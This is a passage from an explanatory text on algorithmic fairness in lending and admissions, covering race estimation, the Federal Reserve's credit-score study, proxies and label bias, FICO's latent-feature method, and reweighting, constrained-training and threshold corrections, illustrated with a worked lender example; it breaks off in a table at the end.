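Even with perfect labels, a small test set can hide a large gap. The 95% margin of error for a rate r measured on n people is roughly 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). For a true positive rate of 80% measured on 500 good borrowers from B, the margin is 3.5 percentage points. With 50 good borrowers it is 11 points, so the lender could easily miss a true gap of 10 points. Only people who repay count toward this rate, so a test set with 100 people from B may contain just 50 useful cases. Finding no significant gap in a small group therefore does not show that the model is fair to that group.

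Groups also overlap, and checking them one at a time can miss unfairness to people in a particular combination of groups. For example, 1,000 equally qualified people might apply for loans, with 250 each of younger men, older men, younger women and older women. A model approves 200 of the younger men and 200 of the older women, but only 50 from each of the other two groups. It approves 50% of each sex and 50% of each age group, so it satisfies demographic parity for both, even though a younger man is four times as likely as a younger woman to get a loan.

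Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Five yes-or-no characteristics define 32 groups, so a test set of 1,000 people has an average of about 31 people per group. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each group, a fair model will produce an average of 1.6 false alarms. Auditors can choose the most important combinations in advance, or treat the first results as tentative and check them on new data.

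### When nobody recorded the group

American law generally prohibits lenders from asking about race on applications for loans other than mortgages, so testers often have to estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname with the racial makeup of their neighborhood. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If someone with that surname lives in a neighborhood that is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans, the odds that the person is Black are four to one, which gives an estimated probability of 80%.

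The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published its version of the method in 2014. It reported that the estimates correlated highly with mortgage applicants' stated races, and it used them in cases that led to large fines for some auto lenders. Woodford and McBurnett (2021) judge the method much less favorably in *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models*. They started with about 300 million American credit records and compared BISG with a commercial database of people's ethnicity. When they counted people as Black only if their BISG probability was at least 80%, 27% of those people were classified differently in the database. With a cutoff of 50%, 48% were.

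The commercial database used for comparison also guesses ethnicity. Woodford and McBurnett assume it is correct, so their figures measure how often the two guesses differ, not how often BISG is wrong. They also found addresses through property-tax records, which removed roughly half of the people, mostly those who didn't own property. Only 20% to 24% of the original records remained at the end. They conclude that the available data are not good enough to test credit scores for unequal effects. Both work for Equifax, a credit bureau with an interest in how people judge those scores.

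Still, errors of this size could seriously distort an audit. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B, and 27% of the people an auditor assigns to B really belong to A. If the errors are random, B's approval rate will appear to be 58%, and the gap will shrink from 30 points to 22. But the errors may not be random. BISG assigns its highest probabilities to people in segregated neighborhoods, and if those neighborhoods are poorer, counting only people above a high probability cutoff could exaggerate the gap.

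Some testers use the racial makeup of an area without guessing anyone's race. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the VantageScores of about 500,000 people in North Carolina. It uses the racial makeup of each ZIP code's residents and, separately, of its mortgage applicants, because people who seek credit may differ from their neighbors. Using area data avoids some of BISG's errors, but when a ZIP code has low scores and many Black residents, testers can't tell from that which residents have the low scores. In 1980, a federal court in Georgia found that a chart comparing a company's credit approvals with the racial makeup of Atlanta's ZIP codes did not establish even a preliminary case of discrimination.

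### A test of American credit scores

Congress ordered a study that avoided most of this guessing. For the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), economists took the credit records of 301,536 people from June 2003 and checked 18 months later who had fallen seriously behind on a debt. They obtained the race of most of these people from the Social Security Administration. They had two commercial credit scores for most people, one of them VantageScore, but did not have the FICO score.

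On one commercial score, which uses a scale from 1 to 100 to show where a person ranks in the population, white people averaged 54.0 and Black people averaged 25.6. The economists wanted to know whether any of this gap arose because some inputs were proxies for race. They couldn't take a commercial model apart, so they built their own, choosing 19 inputs from the 312 items that credit bureaus supply to developers.

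They then refitted the model in two "race-neutral" ways. The first used only white people's records. The second used everyone's records and included race during fitting, so that the other inputs could not take on its effect, but ignored race when calculating scores. If an input had predicted default partly because it was correlated with race, its weight would change. For example, if a missed payment raised the risk of default by 5 points among white people but by 8 points in the full data, the extra 3 points might come from its correlation with race.

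The race-neutral models hardly changed the scores. In the original model, the average score for Black people was 28.3 points lower than for white people, and the race-neutral models raised it by only 0.1 point. Scores changed by 5 points or more for about 2% of all people. The Federal Reserve Board also looked at loans from finance companies, because critics suspected that penalizing people for having them was unfair to Black borrowers. Adding or removing inputs about these loans barely changed the racial gap.

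For age, however, the ordinary model gave people aged 62 or older scores about 1.5 points lower than an age-neutral model did, and people under 30 scores about 0.4 points higher. The economists traced most of these differences to the average age of a person's accounts, which predicts default better among people of the same age than across ages. The effect was small, and dropping average account age would have made the model less accurate.

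This is good evidence that the model's inputs were not standing in for race. But the test checks only for that, so a model can pass it and still treat a group badly. Suppose the lender that has correct records and uses only file strength as an input refits its model on group A alone. The predicted repayment rate for weak files falls from 30% to 20%, but strong files still rank above weak ones. The Federal Reserve Board's scores were ranks, so its test would find no change, even though the lender's model approves far fewer of B's good borrowers than of A's.

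The study also tested something close to calibration. Black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than other people with the same scores, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants fell behind less often. By this measure, the scores understated the risk of lending to Black borrowers on average and overstated it for recent immigrants, whose short American credit histories made their records resemble those of young people. Differences in interest rates and other loan terms explained almost none of these gaps. The Federal Reserve Board cautions that it had no data on individuals' wealth, employment or education, which might explain more of them.

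The scores could be calibrated on average and still be worse at identifying creditworthy Black borrowers than creditworthy white borrowers. Blattner and Nelson later found that scores were less accurate for minority applicants, which means they miss more of those who would repay. The earlier study could also observe repayment only for people who had received credit.

### How FICO and its critics read the evidence

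In *Do credit scores have a disparate impact on racial minorities?*, FICO treats the research as settling the matter. It quotes a 2010 paper in which three Federal Reserve researchers found no sign of such an impact on any racial or ethnic group, or on either sex, but it leaves out the finding about age. FICO also says that the race-neutral models were built for individual groups, such as Hispanic, Black and Asian people, but the only single-race model in the 2007 report used white people's records.

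More importantly, the research did not test FICO's own score. The Federal Reserve Board also warned that its statistical test differed from the legal concept of disparate impact, which considers a lender's business reasons and whether a less harmful alternative exists. FICO argues that calling its scores unfair suggests that someone built racial bias into the formula. But none of the measures above depends on anyone's intentions, and a formula that nobody meant to be biased can still lead lenders to refuse more of one group's good borrowers.

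Siskin, Schmidt and Stephens (2021) examine the FICO score directly in the white paper *Algorithmic Credit Scoring and FICO's Role* and conclude that it is free of both "proxy bias and prediction bias". They report that in FICO's tests, people in protected groups did not score lower than other people with the same likelihood of repaying. If the tests were sound, this would be more relevant evidence than the Federal Reserve study. But the tests were FICO's own, and the summary that FICO distributes gives no sample sizes, error rates or results by group. The summary also says that many newer machine-learning methods raise fairness and transparency concerns that the FICO score does not, so it does not support using those methods in lending.

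FICO's competitors want it to disclose more. In American Banker's *Fintechs slam the FICO score. The company’s CEO says it’s evolving*, Teddy Flo of Zest AI, which sells lending software, calls FICO "the biggest black box out there" and complains that it doesn't give lenders reports on the fairness of its model. Will Lansing, FICO's chief executive, replies that the score is "100% explained" because the company tells people which factors it uses and their weights. Those weights show how the score works, but an outsider needs results by group to know whether it treats the groups equally.

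Other critics blame the data. Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance argues that "if you're using biased data, you're going to get biased outputs." She told American Banker that payday lenders do not report on-time payments to credit bureaus, but that the collection agencies that take over unpaid debts do report them. People who depend on these lenders can therefore damage their credit records but not improve them.

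The reporting practice is unfair to people who pay on time. But if it made scores too low for Black borrowers as a group, we would expect them to have repaid more reliably than their scores predicted, and the Federal Reserve study found that they repaid less reliably. The practice may still harm many individuals who are better prospects than the group average indicates.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, says in *Past Imperfect* (2016, updated 2024) that credit scores "work well" as a measurement of inequality. In 2021, the median VantageScore was 639 for Black consumers and 730 for white consumers. NCLC attributes the gap to past and present discrimination, including the government's refusal to guarantee mortgages in Black neighborhoods, which left Black families with less wealth to fall back on when they lost income. It objects that lenders pass this inequality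 on when they use the scores to make decisions. Showing that the scores are calibrated does not answer this objection, because an accurate forecast of default can reflect an earlier injustice.

People with little or no credit history may not appear in these comparisons. According to CFPB figures that NCLC cites, about 15% of Black consumers have no credit record and another 13% have too little on file to receive a score, compared with 9% and 7% of white consumers. An audit of credit scores would therefore leave out more than a quarter of Black consumers.

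## Correcting the inputs: removing group membership, proxies and suspect features

The lender's original model used group membership as an input, learned that only 40% of B's strong files showed repayment, and refused everyone in B. The obvious correction is to delete the group column, and in this case it works. With file strength as its only input, the model learns from all 2,000 strong files together. Since 1,400 of them show repayment, it predicts a 70% chance of repayment for every strong file and approves strong files in both groups. The data are as biased as before, but A's correct labels outnumber B's wrong ones when the groups are pooled.

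The correction fails if another input reveals the group. Suppose the lender also records whether each applicant lives in a certain district, where 95% of B and 5% of A live. The district has 550 applicants with strong files, 475 from B and 75 from A. According to the records, only 250 (45%) repaid, so the model refuses strong files from the district and approves strong files from elsewhere.

| Inputs | Share of A approved | Share of B approved | Good borrowers approved, A and B |
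|---|---|---|---|
| Group and file strength | 50% | 0% | 80% and 0% |
| File strength | 50% | 50% | 80% and 80% |
| File strength and district | 47.5% | 2.5% | 76% and 4% |

Of people with strong files, 80% actually repay, whether or not they live in the district. The district therefore doesn't help the model predict repayment, but it is a strong indicator of whose labels are wrong.

*De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) shows the same effect in real mortgage applications. Tenev took about 2.1 million applications from 2018 and randomly changed some approvals of Hispanic applicants to denials, raising their denial rate from 9.5% to 19.3%. Tenev then trained a model on the altered decisions, using credit scores, debts, income, property details, state and county, but not ethnicity. The model denied 17.3% of Hispanic applicants, so leaving out ethnicity removed only about a fifth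 of the added denials.

Weak proxies are less dangerous. If the lender's district were home to 90% of B and 10% of A, exactly half of its strong files would show repayment. If the groups were any more mixed, the model would approve strong files everywhere. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, are more pessimistic. Using the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, they predicted gender from the other inputs with an AUC of up to 0.65, and concluded that their default models contained hidden bias that standard fairness tests had missed. But a weak proxy shows only that bias could enter a model, and those tests found almost no difference in how the models treated men and women. The lender would get an AUC of 0.65 from a district with 65% of B and 35% of A. About 65% of the strong files there would show repayment, so the model would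 approve them unless the lender required a 70% chance of repayment.

The lender can solve its problem by deleting the district too. In real models, proxies can be combinations of inputs that each look harmless.

### How FICO searches for hidden proxies

FICO's method looks for these combinations inside a neural network. Each unit in the network's hidden layer combines some of the inputs into a latent feature, and the unit's output, called its activation, is higher for some people than for others. In the slides *Ethical AI*, Zoldi and Rahman (2019) illustrate the danger with a population in which 30% of white people, but only 4% of Black people, are wealthy and live in a safe neighborhood. A latent feature that combined income and neighborhood would have a high activation for a much larger share of white people than of Black people, even though neither input is race.

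In an ordinary network every hidden unit combines every input, which makes it hard to tell what any unit has learned. FICO therefore simplifies the network before testing it:

1. Developers train an ordinary network.
2. They add a penalty that pushes the weaker connections to zero, and keep the hidden units that have no more than two inputs left. For any unit with more, they train a small separate network to reproduce its activations using simpler units. They repeat this until every unit has at most two inputs.
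3. For each unit, they plot the activations of people in each group. If the curves are far apart, they treat the latent feature as biased.
4. They forbid the network to combine the two inputs that formed the biased feature, and retrain it.
5. They repeat the test and the retraining until no biased features are left.

The simplification comes from a FICO patent, *System and method for generating explainable latent features of machine learning models* (Zoldi and Rahman, 2021), which is about explaining models rather than making them fair. The limit is usually two inputs because people can't easily picture a relationship in more than two dimensions.

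The method would probably correct the lender's model. A latent feature that combined file strength and district would respond very differently to A and B, so the developers would forbid that combination. This alone would not be enough, because a network that could only add the separate effects of file strength and district would still predict a 49.7% chance of repayment for strong files in the district, just below the cutoff. But the next round of testing would flag the district by itself, and once the developers removed it, the model would approve strong files everywhere.

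### FICO's census experiment

FICO tried the method on the Adult census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000, as 31% of men and 11% of women in the data did. The company trained ordinary networks with and without race and sex as inputs, then simplified them. The simplified networks did not use race or sex even when they were available. Their latent features were similar in both cases, and their performance was close to that of the ordinary network. FICO hypothesizes that an ordinary network uses all available information, while the penalty removes weak relationships, including most of the biased ones.

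FICO then skewed the training data more heavily toward some groups. This time the simplified network did form latent features that responded differently by race and sex. Zoldi acknowledges this failure with heavily biased data, which the cycle of testing, forbidding and retraining is meant to correct. FICO calls the resulting model unbiased, but it does not report how often the model predicted a high income for men and for women, or how often it was wrong about each.

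The finding that the network ignored sex is weaker evidence than it seems. The other Adult inputs are strong proxies for sex, partly because one of them lists many people as husbands or wives. A network gains little predictive value from a sex column when the other columns contain nearly the same information. Ceccon and colleagues' models were not given the sex column either, yet they correctly identified a larger share of the high-earning men than of the high-earning women.

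The test of activations also has problems, because a model whose latent features contain no information about the group must satisfy demographic parity. Demographic parity might be right if the recorded differences between groups are false, but if they are true, the test rejects useful features. For example, if the lender had correct records in which 60% of A but only 40% of B had strong files, the test would flag file strength, the lender's only good predictor of repayment.

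A model can also pass the test and still be unfair. In the earlier example with correct records, half of each group had strong files, so a latent feature based on file strength would have had identical activations in both groups. But the model refused the many good borrowers in group B who had weak files.

Testing features one at a time does not even guarantee demographic parity. If two latent features are each active for half of group A and half of group B, both pass the test. But if they are always active together in A and never together in B, a model that approves people only when both are active will approve half of A and nobody in B.

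The method also cannot detect wrong labels, though it can prevent them from doing harm through a proxy, as in the lender's district.

The choice of data also limits the experiment. Adult dates from 1994, when $50,000 was a high income. By FICO's figures, about 24% of the people in the data earned more than that. A method that works at this cutoff might not work at one that splits women's incomes more evenly.

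There appears to be no published independent test of the method. FICO applied for a patent on it in September 2021. According to Prosecution Insights' *Latent Feature Based Model Bias Mitigation in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a page that tracks the application, the examiner rejected the main claims in February 2026 because earlier patent filings made them obvious, but would allow 8 of the 20 claims if FICO rewrote them. The examiner was judging whether the idea is new, not whether it works. The only evidence that the method produces fair models is one experiment by FICO, which sells it, and that experiment lacks the results by group that would settle the question.

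### How much bias the inputs pass on

The admissions experiment in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, by Calvin Isley, Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel, better shows what removing a proxy can achieve. Its models learned from scores altered to favor men. Their inputs were mostly text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. Another model predicted gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996.

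In the rewriting test, bias is the average difference between the predicted scores for the male and female versions of an application. The researchers proved that

bias = bias with correct labels + label gap × leakage.

The label gap is how much more the errors favor men than women. Leakage measures how well the inputs reveal gender. It is the probability that an applicant is a man given the inputs of the male version, minus the same probability given the inputs of the female version.

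At the largest setting, the label gap was 5 points. Leakage was 0.91, and the bias with correct labels was −0.64 points (in favor of women), so the formula predicts a bias of −0.64 + 5 × 0.91, or about 3.9 points in favor of men. That is very large, since most applicants scored between 10 and 17. With embeddings from a different language model, leakage was 0.67, and less of the gap passed to the models.

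The formula assumes that label errors depend only on the group. The lender's errors also depend on file strength, but the formula still works if we apply it to strong files alone. Among these, wrong labels lower B's recorded repayment rate by 40 points. B makes up 86.4% of the people with strong files in the district and 1.7% of those outside it, so leakage is 0.846. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.846 gives 0.34, so changing an applicant's address from outside the district to inside it should lower the predicted chance of repayment by 34 points. It does, from 79% to 45%.

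The other term in the formula, bias with correct labels, arises when the inputs omit something relevant that is more common in one group. Suppose public service is worth 2 points, and 60% of women and 40% of men have done some. If the inputs reveal gender but not public service, the model will add an average of 1.2 points to a woman's predicted score and 0.8 to a man's. Rewriting a man's application as a woman's then raises his predicted score by 0.4 points, although the labels are correct and his qualifications haven't changed. The researchers show that, for a linear model, this bias equals the change the rewriting makes to each input multiplied by that input's weight, summed over all the inputs.

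They suggest that this could explain why an experimental hiring tool at Amazon penalized résumés containing the word "women's". A model that lacked relevant information correlated with gender might have learned this penalty from fair decisions, although the usual explanation is that Amazon's past hiring was biased. This is speculation about Amazon, but it matters for anyone correcting a model because the two causes need different remedies, and better labels would not supply missing information about qualifications.

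### Redaction, orthogonalization and marginalization

Isley and colleagues compared three common ways of removing a group from the inputs without throwing the rest away.

*Redaction* removes the words that reveal the group before a model reads the text. The researchers replaced names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they", among other changes. A redacted model always passes the rewriting test, because the male and female versions become identical. But the redacted text still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.813, presumably from differences in what men and women had done or how people wrote about them. A model can use these differences to reproduce the bias in its labels, so passing the rewriting test is very weak evidence that a redacted model is fair.

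*Orthogonalization* adjusts the inputs so that they are no longer correlated with the group. The lender could record the district as 1 for people who live there and 0 for everyone else, and subtract each group's average, which is 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B. The adjusted number averages zero in both groups, so a simple linear model can't use it to tell them apart. But it is either 0.95 or −0.05 for people in A, and either 0.05 or −0.95 for people in B. A more flexible model, such as a decision tree, could learn which values belong to which group and use them to identify every person's group exactly, which the original district record did not allow.

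Removing all information about group membership would avoid this, but it would impose demographic parity. Even if women were better qualified on average, a completely orthogonalized model would still admit men and women in proportion to their numbers among applicants. Isley and colleagues warn that this may count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

*Marginalization* averages the predictions a model would make for the same person as a member of each group. In the version Tenev tested, the developer trains the model with the group as an input, then averages over the groups. If the lender does this, the model learns that applicants with strong files repay 80% of the time in A and 40% in B, whatever their district. Weighting these rates by the size of the groups gives 70% for everyone with a strong file, so the model approves them all, including those in the district.

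Including the group during training can therefore work better than leaving it out. The group column accounts for the low recorded repayment in B, so the model does not have to attribute it to the district. The Federal Reserve Board included race for the same reason when it fitted one of its race-neutral credit models.

In Tenev's mortgage data, averaging over ethnicity lowered the predicted denial rate for Hispanic applicants to 13.5%, compared with 17.3% when Tenev left ethnicity out. The two methods predicted the original, unaltered decisions about equally well. Using the more favorable of the two predictions instead of the average gave a rate of 13.6%. Both 13.5% and 13.6% are well above the original 9.5%. This may be partly because Tenev set every model to deny 7.2% of all applicants, the rate in the altered data, although lenders had denied 6.5%.

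The results changed when Tenev instead added the bias by denying applications from the neighborhoods with the largest shares of Hispanic residents. Taking the more favorable prediction now left about two-thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants in place. Averaging worked much better, but only because Tenev averaged over counties as well as ethnicity.

The lender would face the same difficulty if its clerks had mislabeled half of the repaid loans in the district, in both groups. Strong files in the district would then show 40% repayment for both A and B. Averaging over the groups would leave the prediction at 40%, and the lender would refuse these applicants. Averaging over the district too would raise it to 69%. To choose which columns to average over, the lender has to know how the bias got into its records. It also has to know each past applicant's group. Many American lenders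 don't have that information, and using it may be illegal even to remove bias.

In the admissions experiment, marginalization did some harm. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application removed the original model's slight advantage for women without restoring the qualifications that the embeddings had probably missed, so it penalized qualified women. The original scores seem to have been fair. They differed by only 0.17 points between men and women with similar qualifications, a difference that could easily be chance.

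### Choosing inputs from a rubric

Isley and colleagues propose starting with no inputs and adding only those that experts consider relevant. They studied the scoring guide that admissions officers used, watched the officers work, and drew up a list of 396 measures. Of these, 335 come from transcripts, such as grades in calculus, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. A language model then scored every application on each measure. Gender is not on the list, and the measures predict it with an AUC of only 0.617.

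| Method | Bias in the rewriting test | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Full text embeddings | Grows with the bias in the labels | Almost no women at the largest label bias |
| Redaction | None, by construction | The model can still reproduce label bias |
| Orthogonalization | Moderate | A class with lower original scores than the rubric's |
| Marginalization | None, by construction | Far fewer women than with the rubric, and a less academically prepared class |
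| Expert rubric | Almost none | The most gender-balanced class, with the highest original scores |

The rubric gave similar results when the researchers biased the labels by race instead of gender, and when they used other kinds of models. Using only a random tenth of the inputs still kept the bias near zero, though the admitted class was weaker than with the full set.

The comparison somewhat favors the rubric, because the researchers built it from the officers' scoring guide and then judged the models by the officers' scores. They partly addressed this by testing the method on students' first-year grades in quantitative courses, which are less likely to be biased. After they altered these grades to favor men, the rubric models still chose students with better real grades than the embedding models did, and the share of women changed much less. On other measures of academic strength, such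 as test scores, the rubric did well but was not always the best.

A rubric offers little protection if the bias concerns something the rubric should measure. In another test, the researchers raised the scores of applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The rubric models still showed almost no bias in the rewriting test, and they admitted more women than the embedding models did. But an applicant's major was one of the rubric's 396 measures, so the models learned to overvalue the favored majors. As the advantage grew, the original scores of the applicants the rubric models admitted fell, eventually below those of the applicants the embedding models admitted.

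This is the same problem Tenev found with neighborhoods. Hiding a person's group can stop a model from learning a prejudice against the group itself, but the model can still give a legitimate input the wrong weight.

Making a rubric also takes a lot of work and is possible only when experts can state what they are looking for. The researchers tested theirs at a single master's program. The lender could make a similar rubric by asking loan officers which facts bear on repayment, keeping file strength, and dropping the district unless someone could give a good reason to use it.

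### When fewer inputs predict better

Developers may hesitate to drop inputs because a model with less information usually predicts less accurately, but dropping an input can also improve accuracy. In the admissions experiment, a model given only the rubric measures predicted the original scores better than one given both the rubric measures and the embeddings, although it predicted the altered scores worse.

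Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain why. If the labels contain only random errors, more information generally does help. But if the errors are systematic, an input can improve predictions of the recorded label while making predictions of the true outcome worse. The lender's district does exactly this. The table shows the average squared error of the predictions:

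| Inputs | Error against recorded labels | Error against true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| File strength | 0.177 | 0.165 |
| File strength and district | 0.165 | 0.177 |

A lender that tested both models on its own records would keep the district.

The general result compares two models trained on the recorded labels, one with the extra input and one without it. Adding the input changes the squared error against the true outcome by

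V − 2C.

V measures how much the extra input makes predictions differ among people who are otherwise alike. C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome among the same people. It is positive if higher predictions tend to go with higher outcomes, zero if the two are unrelated, and negative if higher predictions tend to go with lower outcomes. The input adds error when C is zero and adds more when C is negative. It reduces the error only if C is more than half of V.

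In the lender's records, applicants with strong files repay 34 points less often inside the district than outside. Using the district would make predictions for these applicants more accurate only if the true difference were more than 17 points, and it is zero.

When an input has only a straight-line effect on the predictions, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive an easier test. Developers should drop the input if, among people who are otherwise alike, its correlations with the recorded label and the true outcome have opposite signs, or if it has no correlation with the true outcome.

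Arrest records could easily give the two correlations opposite signs. Suppose police make an arrest for one crime in two in a heavily policed neighborhood, and for one crime in four elsewhere. A person with two past arrests has probably committed about four crimes if they live in that neighborhood, and about eight if they live elsewhere. If past crimes predict future ones, the person from the heavily policed neighborhood is less likely to offend again, but may still be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests would then give the higher risk score to the person less likely to offend.

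To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because nobody knows who really reoffended, they simulated the true outcomes under different assumptions. The model without location did better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, but adding location helped when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The researchers could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

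A case from health care has better evidence. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues re-examined the program that used predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care, using a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 inputs, including past costs, race, sex and age, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. Among the patients each model selected, they counted how many had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

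The model with fewer inputs found more of these very sick patients and selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places the program had. Both models had the same flawed label, but the smaller one had to rely on signs of illness because it lacked past costs and demographics. Obermeyer and colleagues had obtained a similar improvement by replacing the label, which is more direct if a better label is available for everyone.

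Often a better label is available for only a few people, which may be too few to train a model but enough to decide which inputs to keep. The lender could check the payment receipts of 200 borrowers with strong files, 100 from inside the district and 100 from outside. If about 80 in each group had repaid, the lender would have good reason to drop the district as an input.

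## Correcting the training and the decision thresholds

The lender can keep all its inputs, including the group column, along with the 40% repayment rate that its records show for B's strong files, and change how the model learns from those records or how predictions are turned into decisions. This approach is better when the groups really follow different patterns, because a model without the group column may be unable to learn them. On the lender's records, the main methods all lead it to approve strong files in both groups, but whether it should do so depends on a fact that the records don't contain.

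### Reweighting the records

Ordinary training counts every record equally, but in 2012 Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed giving some records more weight than others. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* that the aim is to remove any statistical relationship between the group and the label. The weight for each combination of group and label is the number of records it would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by the number it actually has.

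Of the lender's 4,000 records, 1,750 show a repaid loan. B makes up a quarter of the records, so it would have 437.5 of the repaid loans if group and label were unrelated. It has only 250, so each of B's repaid loans gets a weight of 437.5/250 = 1.75. By the same calculation, B's recorded defaults get a weight of 0.75, A's repaid loans 0.875 and A's defaults 1.125.

| Group and file | Repaid, after weighting | Defaulted, after weighting | Weighted repayment rate | Model's decision |
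|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 1,050 | 337.5 | 76% | approve |
| A, weak | 262.5 | 1,350 | 16% | refuse |
| B, strong | 350 | 225 | 61% | approve |
| B, weak | 87.5 | 337.5 | 21% | refuse |

The lender needs to know each past applicant's group, but it can use any training program that accepts weights. The method equalizes the labels but not the decisions, and in tests by Agarwal and colleagues, models trained this way often kept a substantial gap in approval rates.

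### Training under a fairness constraint

Agarwal and colleagues' own method keeps adjusting the training until the decisions themselves satisfy a fairness measure. It treats training as a game between two players. One chooses a model, and the other sets a price, λ, for violating the measure. With a single constraint, the first player tries to minimize, and the second to maximize,

error rate + λ × (gap between groups − allowed gap).

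For demographic parity, the game runs as follows:

1. The program trains a model in the ordinary way, so that each wrong prediction costs 1.
2. It compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate.
3. It lowers the cost of approving people in groups with low rates and raises it in groups with high rates. The largest violations get the largest increases in price.
4. It retrains the model with the new costs and returns to the second step. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its choice.
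5. The final product is the whole collection of models trained along the way. For each applicant, the program picks one of them at random and uses its decision.

The lender's program would start by refusing everyone in B, then reduce the penalty for approving them by an amount, d. The average penalty is 1 − q − d for approving people with a recorded repayment rate of q and q for refusing them, so the model approves them if q is above (1 − d)/2. If d is 0.5, the cutoff for B is 25%, and the model approves B's strong files but not its weak ones. A has three times as many people, so the penalty for approving them rises by a third of d, which is too little to change any decision about A.

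The method also works for equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not for calibration or predictive parity. The last two concern the people a model approves or gives a certain score, but the method requires a set of people that doesn't depend on the model. The method uses each person's group during training but not afterward. With more data, the decisions come closer to satisfying the constraint for new applicants, and how quickly this happens depends on the number of records from each group. For most kinds of model, a group needs about four times as many records to halve the remaining error.

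Developers can also allow a small gap, but they should check how their software defines it, because it compares each group with the overall average. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-correction software, warns that the difference between two groups can be up to twice the limit a developer enters, so a limit of 5 percentage points can leave a gap of 10. The original method handles only yes-or-no predictions, but *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to predictions with more than two categories.

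### Separate cutoffs after training

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the trained model unchanged and choose a separate cutoff for each group. For each group, they plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. To satisfy equal opportunity, they find the sets of cutoffs that give the groups the same true positive rate and choose the set with the lowest expected loss from errors.

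The lender's original model scores strong files at 80% in A and 40% in B, and weak files at 20% in A and 10% in B. A cutoff of 50% for A gives a true positive rate of 80%. Any cutoff between 10% and 40% for B gives the same rate on the recorded labels, since 200 of B's 250 recorded repayers have strong files.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate have to match across groups, and the groups' ROC curves may not meet at a useful point. When they don't, Hardt and colleagues use two cutoffs for a group, approving applicants who score above the higher one, refusing those below the lower one, and deciding the cases in between by lottery.

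They prove that if the original scores are the best possible predictions, no other method can produce a more accurate rule that satisfies the same measure. The proof assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. The lender must also know each applicant's group when making the decision, and using that information may be illegal.

On the lender's records, all of these methods amount to the same thing:

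| Method | What the lender adjusts | Values that approve B's strong files but not its weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Weight of B's recorded repayers divided by weight of B's recorded defaulters | Between 1.5 and 9 |
| Constrained training | Discount on the cost of approving someone in B | Between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Separate cutoffs | Cutoff for B | Between 10% and 40% |

The Kamiran–Calders weights have a ratio of 1.75/0.75, or about 2.3, so they have the same effect as a 30% cutoff for B. Weighting the data and changing the cutoff can give different results when a model doesn't use the group as an input, or is too simple to learn a separate rate for each combination of group and file.

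### When a constraint recovers the right rule

People often assume that a fairness constraint makes a model less accurate. On the recorded labels, it usually does. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that the constraint can make the model more accurate about true outcomes. They make these assumptions:

- The records for group A are correct. B makes up a share r of the population.
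- The best rule for predicting true outcomes may be different for each group, but it approves the same share of both.
- That rule is wrong about the same share, η, of each group. This share is less than half, and everyone has the same chance of being one of the mistakes, whatever their inputs.
- B's records may leave people out. They include a share β₊ of the people with good outcomes and β₋ of those with bad outcomes. A share ν of the good outcomes that remain are then recorded as bad. Chance alone determines which people these errors affect.
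- The developer has unlimited data and can train a model flexible enough to learn the best rule.

It follows that the two groups have the same true base rate. Under these assumptions, the most accurate model on the biased records that satisfies equal opportunity is the best rule for the true outcomes, provided that

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

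The lender's best rule, approving strong files in both groups, is wrong about 20% of people (η = 0.2). Group B makes up a quarter of the applicants (r = 0.25), nobody is missing from the records (β₊ = β₋ = 1), and half of B's good outcomes are recorded incorrectly (ν = 0.5). With these values, the two expressions equal 0.40 and 0.65.

Of the 2,000 people with strong files, the records list 1,400 as repaying and 600 as defaulting, a difference of 800, or 40%. Of the 2,000 with weak files, they list 1,650 as defaulting and 350 as repaying, a difference of 65%. The conditions therefore require that the records for both groups combined show most people with strong files repaying and most with weak files defaulting, even if the records for B alone do not.

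Equal opportunity works because random errors leave B's recorded repayers typical of all its repayers. As in the earlier audit, the right rule has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups even on the biased records, so it satisfies the constraint. The lender can refuse everyone in B only if it also refuses everyone in A. Refusing everyone in both groups would avoid 100 recorded errors in B but add 900 in A.

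| Rule | Errors against recorded labels | Errors against true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
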